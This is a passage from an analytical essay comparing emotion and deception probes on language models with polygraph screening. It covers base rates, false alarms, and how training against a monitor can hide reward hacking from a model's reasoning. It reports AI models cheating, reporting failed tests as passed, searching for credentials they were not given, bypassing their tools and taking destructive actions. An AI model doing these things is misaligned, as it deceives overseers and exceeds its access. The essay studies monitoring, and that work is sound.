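Anthropic also found that the effect of individual sparse autoencoder features on behaviour often changed during post-training. If emotion vectors behave similarly, the same reading could mean different things in successive versions of a model.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to stay calm. Training it to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work, and one variant made it slightly more emotional. Direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely, worked much better. Training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to ordinary questions, and the model's scores on maths, science and reasoning tests did not fall.

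The training apparently changed more than the model's wording. Readings of negative emotion in its middle layers fell even when it processed the same highly frustrated text. Changing only the later layers had little effect, whereas changing layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as changing all layers. But Gemma still had the capacity for distress. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

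Training a model to be calm might remove the warning signal without removing the misconduct. Soligo and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured distress rather than cheating or deceit. But they warned that a more capable model might learn to hide its emotions and still act on them. They were particularly wary of training that removes emotion from a model's written reasoning, because people may need that reasoning to monitor it.

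The experiments suggest that the effect of steering a model's emotion representations depends on the type of misconduct. Strengthening "calm" reduced cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but strengthening "peaceful" made Mythos Preview more destructive, and strongly suppressing "desperate" led Qwen to report that failed tests had passed. However, steering temporarily alters a model that has already been trained, and training might have different effects.

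A direct test looks feasible. Jhaveri and colleagues had already found that Gemma 3 27B opened an answer key more often after people rejected its answers. Someone could run the same test on the version of the model that Soligo and colleagues calmed.

Suppose the original model cheats on 200 of 1,000 hard tasks, and a distress monitor flags 120 of those 200. If distress caused the cheating on those 120 tasks, training the model to be calm might eliminate it there and leave 80 cases. If distress only accompanied the cheating, the calmer model might still cheat on all 200. Either way, the monitor would flag almost nothing, so the developer would have to check the model's work to find out which had happened.

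### Google's accidental penalty

The clearest example of training that removed a warning sign but left the misconduct in place involves a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to that reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

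*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

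Suppose that the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, and that there were 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking increased by about a quarter, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. The number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by 10%, so someone who counted only those would have seen an improvement.

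Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although it comes from a single comparison. The effect could be weaker in other companies' models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

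Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic accidentally exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research counts this as at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

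The same risk applies to training against any monitor, including one that reads activations. If a developer subtracts a penalty for a high monitor score, the model learns to maximise

reward = task score − λ × monitor score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by behaving better, but anything else that lowers the monitor's score earns exactly the same reward. If the misconduct also raises the task score, as cheating often does, then keeping the misconduct and losing the signal pays best of all. A developer who penalised "desperate" readings might end up with a less desperate model that cheats just as much, and would have spoiled the monitor that was supposed to reveal it.

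Anthropic used feature activations to search for problems in Mythos Preview, but says it never used them as a direct training signal. At intervals during post-training, it sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature for a concept such as deception, reward hacking or distress reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups, and Anthropic sometimes fixed the problems they found.

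This is much safer than a penalty, because the model gets no reward for a low reading. But the fixes still exert mild pressure in the same direction. Suppose 100 training tasks encourage cheating and the features reveal 50 of them. Once the developer fixes those 50, the alarms stop, and the 50 that remain are ones the features can't reveal. The fixes improve the model, but the developer can no longer take the lack of alarms as a sign that the training is clean.

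### Advantages over a polygraph examiner

Developers can address these problems in several ways that polygraph examiners can't. One is to retrain a probe whenever the model changes, though this needs care. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals. Retraining the truth probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained only once stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on honest conversations, but in conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

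Keeping a probe fixed isn't always better than retraining it. When Jayabahu took probes from the game where the number was stated and applied them to the version where the model had to work it out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, whereas retrained probes reached 1.000. A careful developer would run both fixed and retrained probes and test them on known lies. These tests also need repeating after every round of training, because training changes every copy of a model at once, unlike coaching a suspect, which helps only that suspect.

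Developers can also replay a case on different versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before and after post-training. An examiner can't retest a suspect as they were before they learned a countermeasure. Replays can also show whether the model's behavior changed along with the probe reading.

Deliberate countermeasures usually depend on knowing that one is being tested. A person wired to a polygraph always knows, but nothing in a conversation shows a model that its activations are being read. Models sometimes suspect a test for other reasons. Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns during automated audits, usually with no mention of it in the text. It found very few signs in transcripts of ordinary internal use, so readings from real use may be more natural than readings from staged tests.

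A developer can read thousands of signals from a model at the same moment, so training that weakens one could leave others intact, provided that the developer hasn't trained against them all. In the session where Mythos Preview searched for credentials it hadn't been given, a feature for security risks became active when the model first inspected a running process and grew stronger as the model scanned the computer's memory. Another feature tracked persistence after failure, and a third, which responds to words like "jackpot", grew stronger as the search began to succeed. The activation verbalizer's descriptions of the plan included the word "risky". An emotion probe alone might have registered only excitement or frustration.

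## False alarms in screening and deployment

Most employees are not spies, and most conversations with a language model presumably contain no deception. A test that checks all of them has far more opportunities to be wrong about an honest case than to be right about a dishonest one. How much this matters depends on the base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

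positive predictive value = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are deceptive. In the formula, b·s is the share of all cases that are both deceptive and flagged, and (1 − b)·f is the share that are honest but flagged.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it expected from real screening. The outcome depends on where the agency sets the threshold:

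| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the sensitive threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it finds. With the strict threshold, it has to investigate only 41 people, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Switching from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and puts about 260 more loyal employees under investigation for each of them.

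Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the base rate is this low. The strict test gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but an agency that skipped the polygraph and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9% of them.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone isn't a spy. Each employee starts with a 0.1% chance of being one, and passing at the strict threshold lowers that only to 0.08%. Yet the Council talked to officials at several agencies and reported a widespread belief that someone who passes is "cleared".

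Agencies seemed to favour thresholds that flagged few people. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people showed a significant reaction or disclosed anything of substance. The Council thought Robert Hanssen, who spied inside the FBI for 15 years, could probably have taken three such tests without being caught before he did considerable damage. If each test catches 20% of spies and the results are independent, a spy will pass three in a row about half the time.

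The base rate matters more than the quality of the test. The Council took a test with an AUROC of 0.80 that catches half of all liars, and applied it to criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty. Of those who failed, 81% were guilty. When it applied the same test to employees, one in 1,000 of whom was a spy, only 0.4% of those who failed were spies. An AUROC of 0.90 would raise that share to only about 1.4%.

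Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but not the chance that a particular loyal employee will fail. The Council made this point about a claim by a commission on FBI security that testing only the employees who posed the greatest risk would minimise false positives. A failed test becomes stronger evidence of spying only if the people selected are more likely to be spies.

### How screening affected employees

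The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in 1999 after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the programme started with about 800 employees. Congress expanded it twice, and a later plan would have covered more than 20,000. Many scientists at the laboratories objected.

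When the National Research Council published its criticisms in 2003, the department at first kept the programme, arguing that it already used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, as the Council had recommended. After senators complained, the department stopped screening employees without a specific cause in 2006, except for a smaller number of random tests. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

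Using a failed test only to start an investigation is sensible, but false alarms can still do harm. The Council cites a finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years. Their careers suffered without any finding of guilt. Some talented people may also avoid security work because they fear failing the test.

Congress had already passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which generally bars private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, or from punishing them for refusing or failing one (Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #36*, 2008). The Act doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments.

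The Act lets an employer that has lost money or property test an employee who had access to it and whom the employer reasonably suspects. This exemption makes statistical sense because access and suspicion both raise the base rate of guilt among those tested. The exemptions that let security firms and drug manufacturers test certain job applicants are harder to defend on these grounds, since there may be no reason to suspect any of the applicants.

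The CIA's experience with Aldrich Ames shows how missing one spy can lead to more false alarms. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994), the agency's inspector general criticised the polygraph staff for passing Ames despite some indications of deception. Security officials also failed to follow up on information about his lavish spending. The examiners may therefore have been as much to blame as the polygraph, and we can't estimate the test's sensitivity from one case.

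John Sullivan was a CIA polygraph examiner from 1968 to 1999. In *CIA and the Polygraph*, Sullivan (2017) recalls that when he joined the agency, the head of the polygraph unit said it would rather let ten dishonest people through than accuse one honest person. Sullivan writes that after Ames's arrest in 1994, examiners became afraid to pass anyone. One manager ordered every subject back for more testing, however good their charts were, and "inconclusive" became the favoured verdict.

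Sullivan says that honest people ended up with no better chance of passing than dishonest ones. If that is true, the likelihood ratio had fallen to 1, and a failed test was no evidence of deception. The agency had made its examiners more suspicious without making them better at telling spies from loyal employees. Sullivan still considers a properly conducted polygraph test an effective screening tool.

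### Admissions and deterrence

The agencies' best argument for polygraph tests is that they get people to admit things. According to Sullivan, more than 100 CIA employees lost their clearances in the first year of testing because of information that came out during their tests. In 1985, an employee named Sharon Scranage confessed to spying for Ghana after five days of testing and interrogation. Investigators can check a confession against other evidence, so it can be valuable even if the chart that prompted it was meaningless.

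Examiners often make this argument. Thomas Mauriello, who has conducted about 1,200 tests, says in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that the polygraph is most effective at prompting confessions. Some people confess before Mauriello attaches the sensors. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1983 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about admissions than test results.

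The other main benefit is deterrence, because employees who expect a polygraph test may avoid misconduct. The Energy Department gave this as a reason for its programme. It also hoped to learn of leaks sooner, grant interim clearances faster, and give employees under suspicion a quick way to resolve the suspicion. The CIA has cited classified research in support of the polygraph's accuracy, but the Office of Technology Assessment did not review that research.

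The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value for deterrence and for eliciting admissions. Officials told the Council that it revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. But the Council found no studies that measured what the polygraph added to other sources of information, and couldn't tell whether the polygraph worked because it was accurate or because people believed in it. A fake polygraph that people believed in might produce just as many confessions.

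Acting on a useful admission can still lead to a bad outcome. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. According to a report by the U.S. Congress, he grew increasingly bitter and decided to retaliate by betraying CIA operations to the Soviet Union. The test had shown that he was unsuitable for secret work, but firing him gave him a motive to reveal the secrets he already knew.

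An emotion probe wouldn't provide either of these benefits by default, because a model that doesn't know anyone is reading its activations has no extra reason to avoid deception or confess to it. A developer could tell the model about the probe, but any deterrence would then come from the warning, which might work equally well if the probe were useless. The warning might also make the model behave as if it were being tested. The case for using an emotion probe therefore depends more on its accuracy than the case for using a polygraph does.

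### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

US agencies have recently expanded their use of polygraphs to find employees who talk to journalists. Michigan Public reports that the FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was doing this, and that the Department of Homeland Security said it "can, should, and will polygraph personnel". Some tests concerned unclassified information, according to Reuters reporting quoted in *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks*.

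An FBI spokesperson said the leaks could have damaged the bureau's security protocols. In the Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*, a former head of an FBI field office says the tests put "morale in the toilet". FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he did not order polygraph tests, but people familiar with recent tests had told the *New York Times* that he did, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

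Finding the source of a known leak is statistically much easier than finding an unknown spy. Suppose 20 people had access to the information and one of them leaked it. At the Council's sensitive threshold, a failed test would raise the chance that someone was the leaker from 5% to about 21%. That could help investigators decide where to look first, but about three innocent colleagues would also fail.

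Random testing lacks this advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in October on a draft Pentagon policy of random polygraphs for people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff who have access to classified information. Officials had not yet approved the policy.

In 2026, the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff. TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* says the questions covered leaks to journalists, including leaks about a munitions shortage in the conflict with Iran. Nobody failed, according to CBS News sources cited in the Libertarian Institute's *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers*.

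That result is less reassuring than it sounds. At the Council's sensitive threshold, about 8 of 50 honest people would fail, and the chance that none would is around 1 in 6,000. The examiners probably used a much stricter threshold, or used follow-up questions to clear people who reacted. At the Council's strict threshold, all 50 honest people would pass about 82% of the time, but 80% of leakers would pass too.

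The consequences of a failed test can also depend on who fails it. Sakellariadis (2025), in *Acting CISA director failed a polygraph. Career staff are now under investigation*, reports that the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency failed a polygraph after seeking access to sensitive intelligence. At least six employees who organised the test were suspended with pay, and the Department of Homeland Security investigated whether they had given false information about the need for it. The result may have been a false alarm, but polygraphs are too inaccurate to settle the question.

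### A million transcripts

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer on a larger scale. Suppose the developer runs a deception probe on 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe catches 95% of the deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of the honest ones, which is roughly as good as the best benchmark results.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
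| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.94% of the flags are correct. The assumed 1% false positive rate isn't especially pessimistic. When Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out secret tasks undetected, a monitor that read the transcripts flagged about 2% of the harmless transcripts.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the true rate surely varies between models and tasks. With the same probe, the share of flags that are right would change as follows:

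| Deceptive transcripts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

A probe that raises too many false alarms to screen ordinary conversations could therefore still be useful on tasks where misconduct is common, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. If the base rate of misconduct is 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct.

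It's also difficult to show that a false positive rate is so low. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million transcripts would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and only 3% of the flags would be right. This estimate also assumes that the test transcripts resemble the ones the probe will be used on in practice.

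An emotion probe would probably do much worse. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' task badness direction had an AUROC of 0.77 for cheating. The Council's hypothetical test with a slightly higher AUROC, 0.80, catches 50% of deceptive cases and flags 12% of honest ones. On the million transcripts, it would flag 50 deceptive ones and about 120,000 honest ones, so roughly one flag in 2,400 would be correct.

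#### Adding a second check

The usual remedy for a weak screening test is to follow it with a better one, as doctors do when they use mammograms to select patients for biopsies. The National Research Council noted that polygraph screening has no comparable follow-up test, which leaves agencies with slow and expensive investigations.

Suppose the developer applies a second check to the 10,094 transcripts that the first probe flagged. The check correctly flags 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That leaves about 86 deceptive transcripts and 100 honest ones, so 46% of the remaining flags are right, and a small team could review them all.

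This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the first probe's false alarms, about 2,000 honest transcripts remain flagged, and only 4% of the flags are correct. This could happen even if the second check has a false positive rate of 1% across all honest transcripts, because the ones the first probe misclassifies may also be the hardest for the second check to classify.

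A second emotion probe on another layer of the same model would be a poor follow-up check because it would react to many of the same frightened users and failed attempts. A language model that reads the transcript may be better, but an alarming conversation could mislead it too. The most useful follow-up would rely on different evidence, such as running the model's code to see whether it does what the model said it would.

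#### Many chances to be wrong

The false alarm rate also depends on how often an operator takes a reading. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one session. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest session of 500 steps is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

To keep that chance at 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. Long sessions are also more likely to contain failures and repeated attempts, so an emotion probe could raise more false alarms in them than calculated here.

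In practice, the errors won't be independent. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step produces an average of half a false alarm per 500-step honest session, however the alarms are distributed. If they always come in runs of ten, only about 5% of honest sessions will contain any. Such clustering would save reviewers a lot of work, but the same kinds of honest session would keep setting off the monitor.

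### Where an emotion probe's false alarms would fall

An emotion probe's false alarms would probably cluster in conversations with distressed users, sessions with broken tools, and impossible tasks, since these can raise distress readings even when the model is honest. Fiction about frightened people and honest warnings about danger would also be likely sources.

An average false positive rate can hide this. Suppose 2% of honest conversations are of these kinds and a probe flags 40% of them, but flags only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is

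0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 1%

The developer could truthfully report a false alarm rate of 1% even if 80% of the false alarms came from 2% of the conversations. A user describing an eviction or a violent partner would be 200 times as likely to trigger a false alarm as someone asking for a recipe. If the operator blocked the model's reply after each alarm, it would disproportionately deny answers to the people who most needed them.

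The operator could instead compare each conversation with others of the same kind. Setting a higher threshold for conversations with distressed users could lower the false positive rate in those conversations to 1%, but the probe would also miss more of the deception in them. If deceptive and honest replies to distressed users produce the same emotion readings, no threshold will separate them.

### Log, review, pause or block

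The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. The operator can log the flag for later, have someone review the transcript, pause the model until a person approves its next step, or block the output.

| Response | Main cost of a false alarm | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Storage and some loss of privacy | Weak signals and changes over time |
| Review | Staff time, and a stranger reading a private conversation | After a second check has removed most false alarms |
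| Pause | Delay for an honest user | Before an action that is hard to undo |
| Block | A lost answer or an abandoned task | When other evidence also points to serious harm |

Reviewing all 10,094 flags in the million-transcript example, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours, or 18 hours for each of the 95 deceptive transcripts. After the second check, review would take about 20 minutes per deceptive transcript if the two checks' errors were independent, and about 4 hours if the second check also flagged 20% of the false alarms. Reviewers might also become careless after reading a hundred harmless transcripts for every deceptive one.

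Blocking needs a stronger justification. Let H be the harm that blocking a deceptive output prevents, and C the harm of blocking an honest one. If p is the chance that a flag is right, blocking every flagged output does more good than harm only when

H / C > (1 − p) / p

For the first probe, the right-hand side is 9,999 / 95, or about 105. That ratio might be acceptable when the model is about to release dangerous software and a false alarm would at worst make the user ask again. It's too high for ordinary conversations, where most deception would do limited harm and a wrongly blocked reply could leave someone without help.

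Pausing is a reasonable compromise when a particular action is dangerous. If an agent is about to delete a database, asking a person to confirm takes little effort and may prevent an irreversible mistake. But Mythos Preview's destructive actions tended to follow positive emotion readings, so an alarm for desperation could easily miss them. It would be simpler and safer to require approval for every database deletion, without using a probe.

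Sofroniew and colleagues also suggested calming the model when an emotion reading is high. Doing this automatically would be risky because strengthening calm emotions reduced some kinds of misconduct but increased others. It would also affect the many honest sessions that trigger false alarms, including those where the model has good reason to be cautious.

Logging a flag is the least harmful response and suits a weak signal best. The operator may learn almost nothing from one flag, but a sudden rise in flags might mean that a tool has stopped working or that a new version of the model behaves differently. The operator can then look for a common cause without treating any single conversation as suspect.

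### Probes already in use

It's unclear whether any developer uses emotion probes to monitor users' conversations live. Sofroniew and colleagues proposed doing this. Anthropic has used emotion probes to study transcripts and has tracked apparent distress in Mythos 5 partly with internal probes. None of this is an alarm that interrupts a model during a conversation, but a company could run one without announcing it.

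Developers use probes in production to detect misuse, such as attempts to get dangerous information. In systems introduced in 2026, a probe reads the model's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. If the probe flags 1% of exchanges, the developer needs to run the stronger classifier only on those. A fair number of false alarms is tolerable at the first stage because most users never notice them.

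This design works best when the second classifier can find the problem in the text. A good classifier can usually recognise a request for help making a weapon, even if the user disguises it. A lie about what a model did may look just like an honest report, so the second stage might need to inspect files or repeat the work. An emotion probe could be the first stage of a similar system, but only if it caught enough of the deception to justify the follow-up checks.

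The best-documented use of internal readings to look for misconduct is from Mythos Preview's training, when Anthropic ran a pipeline that flagged transcripts with feature readings in the top 1% of a reference set. Anthropic had not used the method on that scale before.

A top-1% threshold controls the amount of review work, but the share of transcripts it flags is a poor measure of misconduct. If the new transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 1% of them whether the model is deceptive in half of them or none. A rise to 4% would show that something had changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

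Because false alarms cluster, discarding whole groups of harmless transcripts, as Claude did in this pipeline, can remove hundreds of them in one decision. If the researchers applied this step to the 10,094 flags in the earlier example, and it removed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the deceptive transcripts, about 8% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, a deceptive transcript may resemble the harmless ones in its group and be discarded with them.

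The pipeline produced several useful findings. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model decided its tools were inadequate for a task in a web browser, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did this. Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that reading activations can help developers monitor training, but it doesn't report what share of the flags were useful.

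### Finding faulty tasks

The pipeline also flagged the session in which the model emptied files that it couldn't delete. This was a false alarm for deception, but it led the researchers to a bug in the task.

An emotion probe could be quite good at finding faulty tasks like this one. These tasks cause false alarms when the probe is used to detect lies, but developers want to find them. If a probe flags 1,000 training transcripts for high distress, and 300 of them involve broken tools or impossible tasks while 5 involve deception, then 30% of the flagged transcripts contain a faulty task and only 0.5% contain a lie.

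Checking for a fault is also easier than checking for a lie, because an engineer can run the tool or try to solve the task without working out what the model believed. Several flags may come from the same task, so one repair could prevent many of them. If the task is fine, the engineer has spent a few minutes checking it, and nobody has wrongly concluded that the model is deceptive.
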